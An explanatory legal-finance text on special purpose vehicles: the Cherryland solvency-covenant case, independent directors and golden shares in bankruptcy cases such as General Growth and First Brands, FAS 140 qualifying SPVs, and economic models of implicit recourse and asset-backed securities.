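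Under the loan documents, the whole debt became recourse if the borrower, a partnership, failed "to maintain its status as a single purpose entity". The mortgage never defined that phrase, but it listed 15 covenants under the heading "Single Purpose Entity/Separateness". In one of them, the borrower promised that it "is and will remain solvent". Both sides agreed that the borrower had become insolvent.

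Schostak and the partnership argued that solvency was unrelated to single-purpose status. The mortgage stated that its headings were only for convenience, so the heading could not turn every promise under it into a condition of that status. They also argued that the solvency covenant was meant to stop owners from draining the company's money. These owners had taken nothing out in the three years before the default, and the mall had failed because the market fell.

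The Michigan Court of Appeals rejected both arguments in *Wells Fargo Bank, NA v. Cherryland Mall Ltd. Partnership* (2011). The phrase appeared in the mortgage only in the heading, so the recourse clause would refer to nothing if the heading did not point to those 15 covenants. The solvency covenant made no exception for a bad market, so insolvency from any cause breached it. The court relied partly on a federal case from Louisiana in which a hotel company had amended its charter without the lender's consent. The court in that case found the company's motive irrelevant, even though the company had never run anything except the hotel.

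The Michigan judges acknowledged that their reading seemed to conflict with the idea of a nonrecourse loan, and it did. An owner needs nonrecourse terms when the property is worth less than the debt, and a company that owns nothing else is then almost certain to be insolvent. Read literally, the covenant removed the protection in the very situation the owner had bargained for it to cover. The judges said that it was not their job to rescue people from bad bargains, and that the legislature should decide any question of public policy.

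The legislature acted within about three months. By then, as Alston & Bird (2012) noted, a federal court in Michigan had issued a similar ruling in *Chesterfield*. At a Senate committee hearing, a mortgage banker testified that borrowers on more than half of the firm's $2.8 billion in nonrecourse loans might count as insolvent. The Nonrecourse Mortgage Loan Act, in force from March 29, 2012, bars lenders from using a borrower's promise to stay solvent after closing as the basis for a claim on a nonrecourse loan. It covers both existing and new loans, and still lets lenders penalize a voluntary bankruptcy filing.

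In *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A. v. Cherryland Mall Ltd. P'ship* (2012), the Michigan Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the appeals court. Wells Fargo argued that the act unconstitutionally impaired its contract and that the supposed industry crisis had been invented to rescue Schostak. In *Wells Fargo Bank, NA v Cherryland Mall Limited Partnership* (2013), the Michigan Court of Appeals found that the act served a broader public purpose, upheld it and ruled that it barred the bank's claim. Ohio passed a matching law, effective in March 2013. But according to Weltman's *The Post-Closing Solvency Covenant as a Carveout in Nonrecourse Commercial Mortgage Loans*, courts in states without such a law could still follow the first *Cherryland* ruling.

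Better drafting would have avoided the Cherryland dispute. In Facciolo and Knight's model clause, the SPV promises to remain solvent only "to the extent there exists sufficient cash flow" from the property, and its owners need not put in more money. Under that clause, an owner would be in breach for draining the rent but not for losing tenants. Cherryland's recourse clause was also unusually strict. Two trade associations had described the typical trigger for full recourse as a "material" breach of the separateness covenants, but the Cherryland documents did not include that word.

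Most of the other covenants in the Cherryland mortgage concern things a borrower can control, such as which bank account it uses, but solvency depends partly on the market. A drafter who wants to punish only misconduct has to describe it, because a court may enforce a promise about results against people who did nothing wrong.

### Which covenants someone can check

An outsider with the right documents can verify some of these promises without knowing much about the business. Others use words like "fair" or "adequate", so two honest people could disagree about whether the SPV has complied.

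| Mostly checkable from records | Needs judgment |
|---|---|
| Bank accounts in the SPV's own name | A fair split of shared overheads |
| No affiliate access to those accounts | Market terms for deals with affiliates |
| Separate books and, where required, tax returns | Adequate capital for foreseeable needs |
| No real estate except the financed property | Enough employees for the business |
| The SPV's own name on invoices and checks | Correcting a "known misunderstanding" about identity |
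| No unauthorized changes to the charter | Trade debts of a normal and reasonable size |

Honest ways of splitting overheads can produce very different charges. Suppose the Ohio office block shares a headquarters costing $120,000 a year with its owner's hotels. If one of the ten people there works on the office block, a split by headcount charges the SPV $12,000. If the block brings in 30% of the group's revenue, a split by revenue charges it $36,000. Someone reading the accounts can see which amount the SPV paid, but not whether it was fair.

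An SPV's own records may not reveal a breach of its ban on guarantees. The manager could sign a guarantee for the hotels and leave the only copy with the hotels' bank. An auditor can confirm that the SPV's books list no guarantee, but that doesn't prove that none exists. For solvency, bank records show whether the SPV is paying its bills on time, but it takes an appraisal to judge whether its building is worth more than its debts.

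The covenants in the left-hand column probably do more to prevent consolidation, at least under the Third Circuit's test. Ambro tolerated doubtful interest and royalty payments between Owens Corning's companies because it was clear which company owned the main assets and owed the main debts. A recourse clause like Cherryland's treats all the covenants alike.

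## Control over the decision to file for bankruptcy

Separateness covenants make it harder for a judge to merge an SPV with its bankrupt parent, but they don't stop the SPV from filing for bankruptcy itself. If it files, the automatic stay covers its assets, and its lenders have to wait much as they would if they had lent to the parent. An owner in trouble may want the SPV to file, because filing halts foreclosure. Lenders therefore want a say in who can make that decision.

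### Why a company cannot promise never to file

American courts will not enforce a clause waiving the borrower's right to file for bankruptcy, although it would be the simplest protection. Such a waiver would let the lender with the most bargaining power opt out of a freeze that protects creditors as a group.

Judges have said little about their reasons. In *Is the Price Right?* (2025), the Delaware bankruptcy lawyer Stephen McNeill calls the policy's origins murky. He cites a 1997 law review article's complaint that courts consistently failed to identify the policy they were applying.

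State law, however, determines who may file on a company's behalf. In *Price v. Gurney* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a federal court must dismiss a petition from people who lack that authority. For a Delaware LLC, the operating agreement determines who has it. So although a lender cannot take away the company's right to file, it can bargain over whose consent the company needs. Most of the litigation is about when a consent requirement amounts to a waiver of that right.

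### Promises from the creditors

Creditors can also push a company into bankruptcy by filing an "involuntary" petition. This generally takes three creditors, or one if the company has fewer than twelve. The non-petition clause guards against such petitions. It commonly lasts until a year and a day after the SPV has repaid its notes, so that a later bankruptcy is unlikely to let anyone reclaim the payments.

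A noteholder gives up little by agreeing not to start a bankruptcy, provided the other noteholders agree too. A bankruptcy would delay payment to all of them, so each is safer if none of the others can start one.

Limited recourse removes the reason to file. Suppose the car loans in the earlier example bring in only $85 million against $90 million of notes. With ordinary debt, the SPV would still owe $5 million, and the noteholders could sue for it or base a bankruptcy petition on it. Under a limited-recourse clause, their claims end when the assets run out, so no unpaid debt remains. The noteholders lose the $5 million either way, because the SPV owns nothing else.

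Neither clause stops the SPV's owner from filing voluntarily. To prevent that, lenders rely on a director.

### A director who can refuse

An **independent director** (or "independent manager" in an LLC) sits on the SPV's board, and the SPV cannot file for bankruptcy without that person's consent. Contracts usually define independence as a lack of ties to the borrower. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *A Not-so-independent Independent Director in a Bankruptcy Remote Structure* quotes a definition that excludes anyone who has been a stockholder, officer or employee of the borrower in the past five years, and any supplier or customer that does more than 10% of its business with the borrower. A director who meets such a definition can still have ties to the lender.

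Those ties mattered in an early case from New York. The developer Morton Ginsberg controlled 38 companies that owned apartment complexes and had borrowed about $277 million in two deals arranged by the investment bank DLJ. None of the companies could file for bankruptcy without a unanimous vote of its board (or its general partner's board). The independent director on each board, Laurence Richardson, was a former DLJ vice president who earned $55,000 a year from serving on boards in DLJ's deals.

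The lenders began to foreclose in 1994, but the boards never met to discuss it. Ginsberg assumed Richardson would block a filing. He arranged for another of his companies to pay a law firm $75,000, and the firm recruited creditors to file involuntary petitions against eleven of the borrowers. When the directors finally met, at the judge's urging, Richardson abstained, which had the same effect as voting no. He said he needed more information but took five weeks to send his questions.

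In *In Re Kingston Square Associates*, Chief Judge Tina Brozman (1997) found that Ginsberg had orchestrated the petitions but refused to dismiss them. The lenders therefore ended up in bankruptcy court, even though the veto had kept the boards from filing. Ginsberg had reason to think the companies could reorganize. One appraisal valued the 38 properties at $884 million, against foreclosure judgments of roughly $370 million, although Brozman considered it only as evidence of good faith. She also saw strong signs that the directors had abdicated their duties, and ordered the appointment of trustees.

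### General Growth Properties

The best-known test came twelve years later and involved General Growth Properties, which owned or managed more than 200 shopping centers in 44 states. A separate subsidiary typically owned each mortgaged mall, and many of these subsidiaries were SPVs.

Cox Castle's *SPE Provisions After GGP*, a law firm's guide, reports that 388 subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy. Judge Allan Gropper (2009), in *In re General Growth Properties, Inc*, counted 388 companies including the parent, of which 360 filed on April 16, 2009 and 28 on April 22. By his count, the parent took 387 other companies into bankruptcy with it, out of a group of about 750.

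The malls were doing well, and the group's operating income from its properties rose 4.5% in 2008, to $2.59 billion. But its typical mortgage ran for three to seven years and required little repayment of principal until a large "balloon" payment at the end, which the group had always covered by borrowing again. In the last quarter of 2008, sales of new bonds backed by commercial mortgages were 98% lower than a year earlier. Between January and mid-April 2009, $1.1 billion of the group's mall debt came due, and the group could not refinance any of it.

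The Tucson mall's SPV, for example, could not replace its $118 million loan when it reached its expected repayment date in October 2008. The interest rate rose from 5% to 9.26%, adding about $5 million a year in interest, and all of the mall's surplus cash had to go toward the loan.

Securitization made mortgages harder to renegotiate. Only a "special servicer" could change the main terms of a securitized mortgage, and it took over only when the loan was in default or close to it. General Growth tried to arrange a meeting of special servicers in February 2009 but canceled it because only one was willing to come.

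#### The malls' cash

General Growth ran the malls as one business from Chicago, with central leasing, accounting and cash management. The parent companies depended on the malls' surplus cash, and after the filing, the group asked to keep moving that cash to them. Many mall lenders objected that this would violate the separateness of the SPVs.

Gropper allowed it, ruling that the SPV structure did not stop the malls from passing on their surplus when the group needed it most. But his order of May 14 also protected the lenders by giving them interest at the ordinary rate, a lien on the cash that left their mall, and a second-ranking lien on certain other properties. The group also had to keep the malls in good repair. The new lender that financed the bankruptcy got no lien that would weaken the existing mortgages.

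#### The managers who learned afterwards

The operating agreements of some SPVs required two independent managers, although MetLife's loans did not. Corporation Service Company, which also handles routine corporate filings, supplied at least two people who served on the boards of more than 150 General Growth companies. Gropper saw no sign that they knew anything about real estate.

General Growth removed these managers from many of the boards before the filing and appointed Charles Cremens and John Howard, whom it described as "seasoned individuals". Its termination letter was dated April 16, the day of the main filing, but gave March 4 as the effective date. The removed managers learned of their removal only after the bankruptcy began. The group's president testified that it wanted people with restructuring experience and kept the change quiet to avoid publicity.

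The new managers did take part in a real review. The boards held seven meetings and three information sessions over about six weeks and checked each company against ten criteria, such as whether its loan was in default or would mature within three to four years. They left 14 companies that met none of the criteria out of the bankruptcy filing.

#### What the managers owed the lenders

Lenders to about 20 of the subsidiaries asked Gropper to dismiss those cases as bad-faith filings. They argued that the companies were solvent and had no mortgage due before March 2010. They also argued that each company had to be judged separately from the group. An officer of one loan servicer testified that the independent manager's role was to prevent a bankruptcy.

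The operating agreements gave the independent managers the same kind of duties as directors of a Delaware corporation. Under a 2007 ruling of the Delaware Supreme Court, directors of a solvent corporation must act for the corporation and its shareholders, and the shareholder here was General Growth. The agreements also said that in voting on bankruptcy, the managers "shall consider only the interests of the Company, including its respective creditors". This clause seemed to support the lenders, because the mortgage lender was the only large creditor, but it applied only "to the extent permitted by law".

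The lenders undermined their own case by insisting that the SPVs were solvent to show that the filings were premature, because solvency meant that the managers owed their duties to the owner. Gropper wrote that lenders who expected an independent manager to serve only to vote against filing "were mistaken". The lenders also conceded that replacing the managers had broken no rule in the SPVs' documents. The two original managers voted to file on the boards where they still served.

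On August 11, 2009, Gropper denied all the motions. The Bankruptcy Code does not require a company to be insolvent before it files, and he saw no reason to make these companies wait until their loans were nearly due. He also held that their boards could consider the interests of the whole group. The loans would have to be refinanced, and the lenders knew that the SPVs depended on the group to do it. He added that a stand-alone company with plenty of cash would not necessarily be acting in good faith if it filed three years before its only debt came due.

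### Did the structure fail?

Pinover, Abrams and colleagues (2009), in *Implications of the ‘Bad Faith Filing’ Decision in GGP’s Bankruptcy Proceeding*, wrote that the GGP ruling called into question the integrity of common forms of real estate finance. Law Journal Newsletters (2009) warned creditors of a solvent SPV not to assume that its independent director would keep it out of a parent's bankruptcy.

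Other law firms were calmer. Ropes & Gray (2009) stressed that Gropper had considered the lenders' fundamental protections as well as the validity of the filings. Gibson Dunn (2009) noted that he had relied on settled law about bad faith and had not rejected the SPV structure itself. Gropper made the same point in his opinion, saying that the lenders would keep the protections they had negotiated, including protection against substantive consolidation.

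Both readings are correct, but they concern different promises. The SPVs were supposed to stay out of the parent's bankruptcy, and they did not. Their lenders were subject to the stay and lost their regular principal payments, while surplus cash went to the parent. But each mall's assets remained available for that mall's own debts, and the parent's unsecured creditors, who were owed billions, could not share those assets equally with the mortgage lender.

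The damage was limited partly because the malls were valuable. Only one of the group's mall lenders, Citibank, claimed that its property was worth less than its loan. The others could expect interest for the delay, which an undersecured lender cannot demand under *Timbers*. MetLife, which had also made a riskier loan secured only by the ownership of an SPV, complained that it was receiving no interest on that loan. The same ruling would have cost lenders much more if the malls had been failing.

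### New terms for independent managers

Drafters responded by rewriting the managers' duties. Many charters now require an independent manager to consider only the SPV and its creditors when voting on bankruptcy, according to *Bankruptcy-Remote Structures Tested in First Brands Group Cases* (Beeler and Roth, 2026). This closely resembles General Growth's wording, but newer agreements can be more explicit. One Chicago apartment company's agreement requires the manager to disregard the interests of affiliates and of any group the company belongs to, and to consider the owners' interests only to the extent of their economic stake in the company itself.

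To prevent secret replacements, the same agreement delays the removal of an independent manager until the lender has had two business days' written notice and evidence that the replacement qualifies. That gives the lender time to consult its lawyers, but perhaps not to do much else. A stricter clause would allow removal only for cause, such as fraud or incapacity. Such a clause would have ruled out General Growth's stated reason, which was a wish for more experienced people.

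### Golden shares

A lender can also try to hold the veto itself. In American bankruptcy cases, a **golden share** is a token stake in a company that lets its holder block a bankruptcy filing. Lenders have obtained such stakes in forbearance agreements, in which they hold off collecting from a borrower that has already defaulted and so has little power to refuse.

The decisions since 2016 fall on both sides:

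| Case | Who held the veto | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Lake Michigan Beach* (2016) | Lender, as a "special member" | Unenforceable |
| *Intervention Energy* (2016) | Lender with one ownership unit | Void |
| *Lexington Hospitality* (2017) | 30% owner tied to a creditor | Unenforceable |
| *Franchise Services* (2018) | Stockholder controlled by an unsecured creditor | Valid |
| *Pace* (2020) | Preferred stockholder with $37 million invested, not a creditor | Void |
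| *PhysIQ* (2023) | Preferred stockholders, by a two-thirds vote | Valid |

In *Lake Michigan Beach*, an Illinois bankruptcy judge objected to a lender's blocking vote because the agreement excluded the company's own interests from the lender's decision. The judge did not object to the idea of a blocking vote. Jones Day's *Chapter 11 Filing Without Consent of Independent Director Dismissed as Unauthorized* (2025) similarly attributes the result to the lender's freedom to ignore the duties that a member of the company would normally owe.

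The Delaware bankruptcy court went further in *Intervention Energy*. According to JD Supra, the company needed the consent of all its members to file, and its lender had become a member by receiving a single unit under a forbearance agreement. The court called this arrangement "tantamount to an absolute waiver" of the right to file. It emphasized that the lender was mainly a creditor and owed no duty to anyone but itself.

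The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Franchise Services*. A company had amended its charter to give a stockholder a veto over bankruptcy filings, and an unsecured creditor controlled that stockholder. The court held that federal and Delaware law allowed this. It reasoned that only a controlling stockholder could owe fiduciary duties, and this one did not control the company. The lack of a duty therefore did not invalidate the veto, although it had counted against the lender in *Intervention Energy*.

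One way to reconcile the cases is to ask whether the veto holder bargained as an owner or as a lender. McNeill describes courts deciding this by looking at when the veto ends. The veto in *Lexington Hospitality* expired once the company repaid the debt, which suggested that its purpose was to protect a loan. In an earlier Georgia case, a 20% owner's veto survived repayment, and the court treated the holder as an owner. *Border Control*, in Business Law Today, predicts that courts will reject vetoes held by a lender that also owns a stake, which is a sensible default despite *Franchise Services*.

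That test does not explain *Pace*, where the stockholder had lent nothing. Judge Walrath held that a stockholder who uses a blocking right owes duties to the company and, when it is insolvent, to its creditors. Another Delaware judge followed her reasoning in *Retrotope* (2022). In *PhysIQ*, Judge Shannon of the same court disagreed and dismissed the bankruptcy. He reasoned that state law decides who may file and that the stockholders had reserved that choice. If insolvency canceled their veto, he said, the exception "would quickly swallow the rule", since companies that want to file are usually insolvent.

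### A manager nobody asked

An independent manager with real duties has a stronger legal position to block a bankruptcy filing than a lender with a golden share. The Chicago apartment company tested this in 2024. It had borrowed $26 million against a building with 69 apartments, and its agreement required an independent manager to consent to any bankruptcy filing. That manager, Lisa Pierro, served more than 500 companies. When the company didn't repay the loan at maturity, the lender began to foreclose. The company filed for bankruptcy the day before a foreclosure hearing.

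Nobody asked Pierro before the company filed for bankruptcy. F. Martin Paris, who signed the petition, testified that he did not believe there was an independent manager and did not recognize her name. Years earlier, he had signed the company's agreement in the space meant for her signature. Pierro learned of the case about two months after the filing, when the lender's lawyers subpoenaed her. She resigned and backdated her notice to August 2022, when the company had last paid the firm that supplied her.

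Judge David Cleary dismissed *In re 301 W North Avenue, LLC* on January 6, 2025. The company had needed Pierro's approval to file for bankruptcy, and it argued that Pierro's resignation amounted to accepting the filing. Cleary thought the resignation suggested the reverse. He also applied Delaware's 2021 procedure for ratifying LLC acts and found that Pierro had not ratified the filing.

Cleary then considered whether the consent requirement was an illegal waiver. The company pointed out that Pierro's post existed only while the loan was outstanding, much like the veto in *Lexington Hospitality*. Cleary found that unsurprising, since the lender had asked for the post. He distinguished Pierro from the lenders in the two 2016 cases because she had to consider the company's interests as well as its creditors' and could investigate before she voted.

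The ruling supports the terms that drafters adopted after General Growth, but the case did not test how an independent manager would vote. The lender's victory was also limited, since Cleary refused to bar another filing because that would have taken away the company's right to decide properly whether to file. The company did file again, according to Bondoro's *Filing Alert*.

### First Brands

The dispute at First Brands Group, a car parts maker, was more like General Growth's. More than 100 of the group's companies filed for bankruptcy in September 2025, including three SPVs that had borrowed against inventory under credit lines of $45 million, $60 million and $100 million. The SPVs' agreements had the newer duty clause and required an independent manager from a nationally recognized provider.

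The SPVs' lenders allege that First Brands removed those managers just before the bankruptcy and replaced them with people who also sat on the parent companies' boards. The new managers soon approved the filings. First Brands says it had first amended the agreements to drop the requirement to use a recognized provider, and that the managers then in office, including the independent ones, consented in writing. If so, the original managers could have vetoed the change but agreed to it.

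The lenders also argue that the SPVs have no other significant creditors, so their bankruptcies benefit only the rest of the group. First Brands and its unsecured creditors' committee reply that the SPVs are too closely integrated with the group's operations to leave the bankruptcy. Beeler and Roth think this argument could influence the court, because investigators may find it hard to separate the SPVs' assets from the group's after the alleged financial irregularities. Poor separation therefore strengthens the argument for keeping an SPV in a bankruptcy that its lenders never agreed to.

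Judge Lopez said in October 2025 that he would decide on the group's bankruptcy financing before taking up the disputes, according to Octus' *First Brands Ad Hoc Group Defend Risky DIP*. The lenders' motions were still pending when Beeler and Roth wrote in early 2026.

In August 2026, Lopez rejected First Brands' plan to fund lawsuits against its financiers and ordered the liquidation of its remaining assets. Global Trade Review's *Litigation plan against First Brands financing companies “not feasible”, court rules* reported that he objected in part because the plan would have transferred legal claims belonging to SPVs outside the First Brands estate. He said the debtors "can't sell what they don't own". His remark was about who owned the claims, so it does not settle whether First Brands could replace the managers as it did.

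## Vehicles that decide nothing, and who decides instead

People inside a typical SPV make few real decisions, and one of them is whether to file for bankruptcy. In a securitization, the contracts settle nearly everything else before investors buy the notes. Gorton and Souleles call such a vehicle a "robot firm". It is **passive**, meaning that nobody in it chooses what to buy, what to sell or when. Robert Herz was chairman of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, when he compared the original idea to a "lock-box" in *Lessons Learned, Relearned, and Relearned Again from the Global Financial Crisis* (2008). Money comes in from the loans and goes out to the investors.

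People still have to make decisions about the loans. When a driver misses a car payment, the servicer decides whether to wait, call or repossess the car. The sponsor decides which drivers to lend to and, in credit card deals, when to add new accounts to the pool. Gorton and Souleles describe this as a split between business decisions, which stay with the sponsor, and financing, which moves to the SPV. The charter's restrictions apply to the SPV, which has the least to decide.

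### The four conditions for a qualifying SPV

For most of the 2000s, American accounting rules gave sponsors a reason to keep their vehicles passive. FAS 140, a standard FASB issued in September 2000, let a sponsor leave the assets and debts of a **qualifying SPV** off its own balance sheet, even if the sponsor kept all of the vehicle's equity. For a bank, this could also reduce the capital regulators required it to hold.

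Rosenblatt and Johnson (2001), in *Securitization Accounting under FASB 140*, a guide from the accounting firm Deloitte, answered the question of what it takes to qualify with "a lobotomy". The standard had four conditions:

| Condition | What FAS 140 required |
|---|---|
| Distinct from the sponsor | The sponsor cannot dissolve the SPV on its own, and in most deals outsiders hold at least 10% of the value of its securities |
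| Limited activities | The founding documents specify every permitted activity, and any change needs the approval of a majority of the outside investors |
| Passive assets | The SPV holds only financial assets that need no decisions beyond ordinary servicing, plus cash and, temporarily, foreclosed property |
| Automatic sales | The SPV disposes of assets only when a specified event forces it to, when an investor or the sponsor exercises an option, or on a closing date fixed at the start |

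FASB drew these lines finely. In one of Rosenblatt and Johnson's examples, an SPV has cash that it will not pay out for 200 days. It may choose between short-term corporate debt maturing in 90 days or 180 days. If it is also allowed to buy 360-day debt and sell it after 200 days, it no longer qualifies. FASB also considered and rejected letting an SPV or its servicer use ordinary commercial judgment about whether to sell an asset after a default.

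Another rule barred a sponsor that held the residual from bidding to take the assets back when the SPV closed and auctioned them. Whatever the sponsor overpaid would have come back to it through the residual, so it could have outbid everyone at no real cost.

The exception for servicing was harder to police. Somebody has to deal with late payers, so the standard allowed decisions "inherent in servicing", but Rosenblatt and Johnson warned that it was not always clear which decisions qualified.

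### Mortgages that needed managing

In 2007, many qualifying SPVs held subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. Large numbers of these borrowers were about to face interest rate increases they could not afford. A servicer can sometimes lose less money by cutting a borrower's rate or extending the loan than by foreclosing. The contracts generally allowed these changes if they were the best way to preserve value for the bondholders.

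The accounting was less clear. Guidance on FAS 140 gave a servicer some discretion to restructure a loan once the borrower had fallen behind, but it did not cover a borrower who was still paying but would soon have to stop. If the power to change such a loan meant that the sponsor still controlled it, the loan would have to go back on the sponsor's balance sheet.

Representative Barney Frank and other members of Congress asked the SEC about this in June 2007. A week later, at the SEC staff's request, FASB convened a meeting of investors, auditors, servicers and bank regulators. Most of them agreed that working out a loan shortly before default takes about the same discretion as working it out afterwards. The SEC's staff adopted that view in a memo that the agency's chairman sent to Frank (Cox, 2007). A servicer could modify a loan once default was "reasonably foreseeable". The participants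 defined that as meaning that someone had contacted the borrower, assessed the borrower's ability to pay and found good reason to think the payments would stop.

That test assumed servicers would look at borrowers one at a time. The American Securitization Forum, a trade group, soon proposed a faster procedure. According to Compliance Week, it was meant to help servicers deal with nearly two-thirds of the 1.8 million subprime borrowers whose rates were due to rise within two years. A servicer could treat a whole category of loans as at risk of default and change their terms by letter. In January 2008, the SEC assured the industry that modifications under this plan would not end the trusts' qualifying status, as Inside Mortgage Finance (2008) reported.

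The SEC is hard to fault for this, since mass foreclosures would probably have hurt the bondholders too. But the vehicles were passive only in the sense that other people made the decisions. FASB had refused to let a servicer use its judgment about selling a single defaulted loan, yet servicers could now rewrite the terms of perhaps a million loans whose borrowers had not yet defaulted.

Herz gave up on the category that spring. In a discussion published in the Journal of Accountancy, he said that subprime loans had never really been "Q-able", because they needed so much management when they went bad. He said FASB was going to "kill Q's". Hardly any assets except Treasury bills were passive enough, he said, and he joked that some people had doubts about those. He later described a nightmare in which he looks up at a 70-story building on Wall Street and sees a sign naming its owner as a qualifying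 SPV. Inside, 10,000 people are managing a supposedly passive entity.

In September 2008, FASB formally proposed abolishing the category, as two SEC officials told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony Concerning Transparency in Accounting* (White and Kroeker, 2008). Under the proposal, all securitization vehicles would face a single test that focused on signs of who controlled them. FASB published the final standards on June 12, 2009, and they were to take effect in 2010 (Federal Reserve, 2009). Herz argued more broadly that if an exception gives companies a result they badly want, then however carefully FASB writes it, companies will stretch it until FASB has to eliminate it.

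### Why a sponsor rescues an SPV it has no duty to rescue

Sponsors also decide whether to support an SPV whose assets perform badly. They sometimes put in money or better assets, although the investors have no right to demand it, a practice called **implicit recourse**. The sponsor cannot promise this support in writing, because a court might then treat the sale of the assets as a loan, and the accounting rules would have put the debt back on the sponsor's balance sheet. Gorton and Souleles built a model to explain why investors can rely on the support anyway.

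The model concerns a bank that funds two projects. The numbers here are invented, and the odds are much worse than a real bank's to keep the arithmetic short. Each project is a batch of loans that costs $100 million. The bank has $40 million of its own and borrows the other $160 million from investors, who want an expected return of 5%. If the bank screens its borrowers carefully, each batch has an even chance of paying $170 million or $50 million a year later. If the bank fails, bankruptcy consumes 20% of what it has left.

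The bank fails only if both batches are bad, which happens one time in four. It then has $100 million, and bankruptcy uses up $20 million of it, so the expected cost is $5 million. If the bank instead moves one batch into an SPV, the bank and the SPV each borrow $80 million. The SPV is built to avoid bankruptcy, so when both batches are bad, only the bank's own $50 million goes through bankruptcy. The expected cost falls to $2.5 million.

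Against this, the model sets the tax advantage of ordinary debt, which the SPV may lose. Leaving out interest, the SPV is worth using if

(1 − *e*)² × *y* × *c* > *t* × [*D*/2 − (1 − *e*)² × *y* × (1 − *c*)]

Here *e* is the chance that a batch is good, *y* is what a bad batch pays, *c* is the share lost to bankruptcy, *D* is the total borrowed and *t* is the tax saving per dollar of debt repaid. The left side is the $2.5 million. The right side is the tax advantage that the bank gives up, which a well-designed SPV may be able to keep. The saving grows with the cost and the chance of bankruptcy, so the model predicts that riskier firms will use SPVs more.

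So far, the bank has chosen which batch goes into the SPV before anyone knows how the loans will turn out. If it can wait until the results are known, it will keep the good batch whenever there is only one, and the SPV will get a good batch only when both are good. The SPV's assets will then pay $80 million on average (a quarter of $170 million plus three-quarters of $50 million), but its investors need $84 million to earn their 5%. A higher interest rate doesn't help them, because the assets cannot pay out more than they earn, so nobody lends to the SPV.

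Investors would lend if they expected the bank to keep an unwritten promise to cover the SPV's debts whenever the bank's own batch was good. The SPV would then default only when both batches were bad, and investors would accept a promised repayment of about $95 million. But when the bank's batch is good and the SPV's is bad, covering the debts costs the bank about $45 million, and nobody can sue it for refusing.

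Repeated dealing can give the bank a reason to pay. The bank wants to use SPVs again next year, and if it refuses to pay, investors will stop buying its SPVs' notes and it will lose the $2.5 million saving every year from then on. At an interest rate of 5%, those future savings are worth $50 million today, slightly more than the $45 million, so the bank pays. At 10% they would be worth only $25 million, and the bank would refuse.

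Gorton and Souleles assume for simplicity that investors punish the bank by never lending again, but they acknowledge that many other patterns of punishment could work. The bank and its investors could also get stuck in an outcome where nobody trusts the unwritten promise and nobody securitizes. When the promise works, they write, the two sides are in a sense "colluding against the accountants and regulators".

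### What credit card investors charged

Sponsors have rescued their vehicles. Gorton and Souleles cite a Moody's list of 14 notable cases between 1989 and 1996, and a study by Higgins and Mason of 17 rescues by ten banks between 1987 and 2001. Higgins and Mason found only two troubled credit card deals in that period that the sponsor did not support, and both sponsors failed.

That fits the model, in which the bank supports the SPV only when it can afford to. Investors should therefore charge more when the sponsor looks weak, however good the SPV's assets are. Gorton and Souleles tested this on credit card notes issued between 1988 and 1999. They first measured how much interest the senior notes, all rated AAA by Moody's, paid above LIBOR, a benchmark rate. Their regressions adjusted for the year and for fixed differences between trusts, so the estimate came mainly from trusts whose sponsor's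 credit rating had changed.

| Extra interest, compared with an AA-rated sponsor | Few controls (229 notes) | All controls (167 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor rated A | 0.24 points (not significant) | 0.36 points |
| Sponsor rated Baa or Ba | 0.46 points | 0.51 points |

The full set of controls included the note's maturity, its protection against losses, the age of the card accounts and the cardholders' default rate. The average senior note paid only 0.48 points above LIBOR, so the 0.46-point penalty for a weak sponsor was about as large as the whole average premium. On the $90 million of notes in the earlier car loan example, that penalty would cost about $414,000 a year. When Gorton and Souleles added the junior notes to the sample, the penalty for a weak sponsor was 0.42 points, more than the 0.29 points investors charged for holding a junior note.

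Their second test, of whether riskier banks securitize more, gave weaker results. It used 5,012 quarterly observations of almost 400 banks from 1991 to 2000. Across banks, those rated Baa or Ba were the most likely to securitize credit card loans, but A-rated banks were less likely to do so than AA-rated ones. The expected pattern appeared when they followed the same banks over time. Among banks that securitized, the riskiest had securitized a share of their assets about 3.4 percentage points larger than AA-rated banks had, but this difference fell just short of significance at the 5% level.

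In a published comment on Gorton and Souleles, the economist Peter Tufano found the pricing result strongly suggestive but not conclusive. A lender with financially weak customers may have a poor credit rating and also put poor loans into its SPVs, so investors could be charging for the risk of the loans rather than the risk of the sponsor. Gorton and Souleles had controlled for the quality of the card accounts, but Tufano was not convinced this was enough. He also doubted that saving on bankruptcy costs was the main reason for securitization, since sponsors also want more favorable accounting, lower taxes and lighter capital rules.

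Another possible explanation for the extra interest is that investors were charging partly for the disruption that a sponsor's insolvency would cause. The sponsor is usually also the servicer, and its insolvency can trigger early repayment of the notes. Under either explanation, investors did not treat the SPV as independent of its sponsor.

Implicit recourse is legal only if nobody actually promises it. White and Kroeker describe a case in which the SEC alleged that Doral Financial, a Puerto Rico lender, had wrongly booked profits on the sale of about $3.9 billion of mortgages to First BanCorp. The written contracts limited First BanCorp's recourse to Doral, so an auditor who read only those would have seen a sale. But according to the SEC, a Doral executive and a former director had orally agreed to more recourse. Doral settled for $25 million and First BanCorp for $8.5 million.

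### When the bankrupt sponsor needs the assets

In Gorton and Souleles's model, keeping assets out of bankruptcy saves money because bankruptcy is wasteful. *Asset-Backed Securities*, a Columbia Business School working paper by Ayotte and Gaon (2004), argues that it can also lead to better decisions about whether a bankrupt company should continue. The effect depends on whether the company can do without the assets it sold.

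The argument starts with the new lender who finances a company during Chapter 11 and is repaid before its existing unsecured creditors. Suppose a bankrupt manufacturer needs $100 million to continue, but the continued business would be worth only $80 million, so it should close. If it still owns $40 million of unpaid customer bills, it needs only $60 million from the new lender, who will lend because it gets first claim on a business worth $80 million. The old creditors get the remaining $20 million instead of the $40 million they would have received if the company had closed. If the company had sold the bills to an SPV, the new lender would have had to lend the full $100 million and would have refused.

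Customer bills are replaceable because a company can use cash instead. Ayotte and Gaon contrast them with necessary assets, such as a specialized plant or the inventory that customers are waiting for. If an SPV owns those, its investors can hold out for a high price and may misjudge how much the company can pay.

Suppose the SPV owns inventory that would fetch $30 million elsewhere, and the company needs another $100 million to continue. The company knows what the continued business would be worth, but the SPV's investors know only that it is between $100 million and $200 million, with every value equally likely. In Ayotte and Gaon's model, the investors do best by demanding $65 million. The company can pay that only if the business is worth at least $165 million, so it closes if the business is worth between $130 million and $165 million, even though it would be worth saving.

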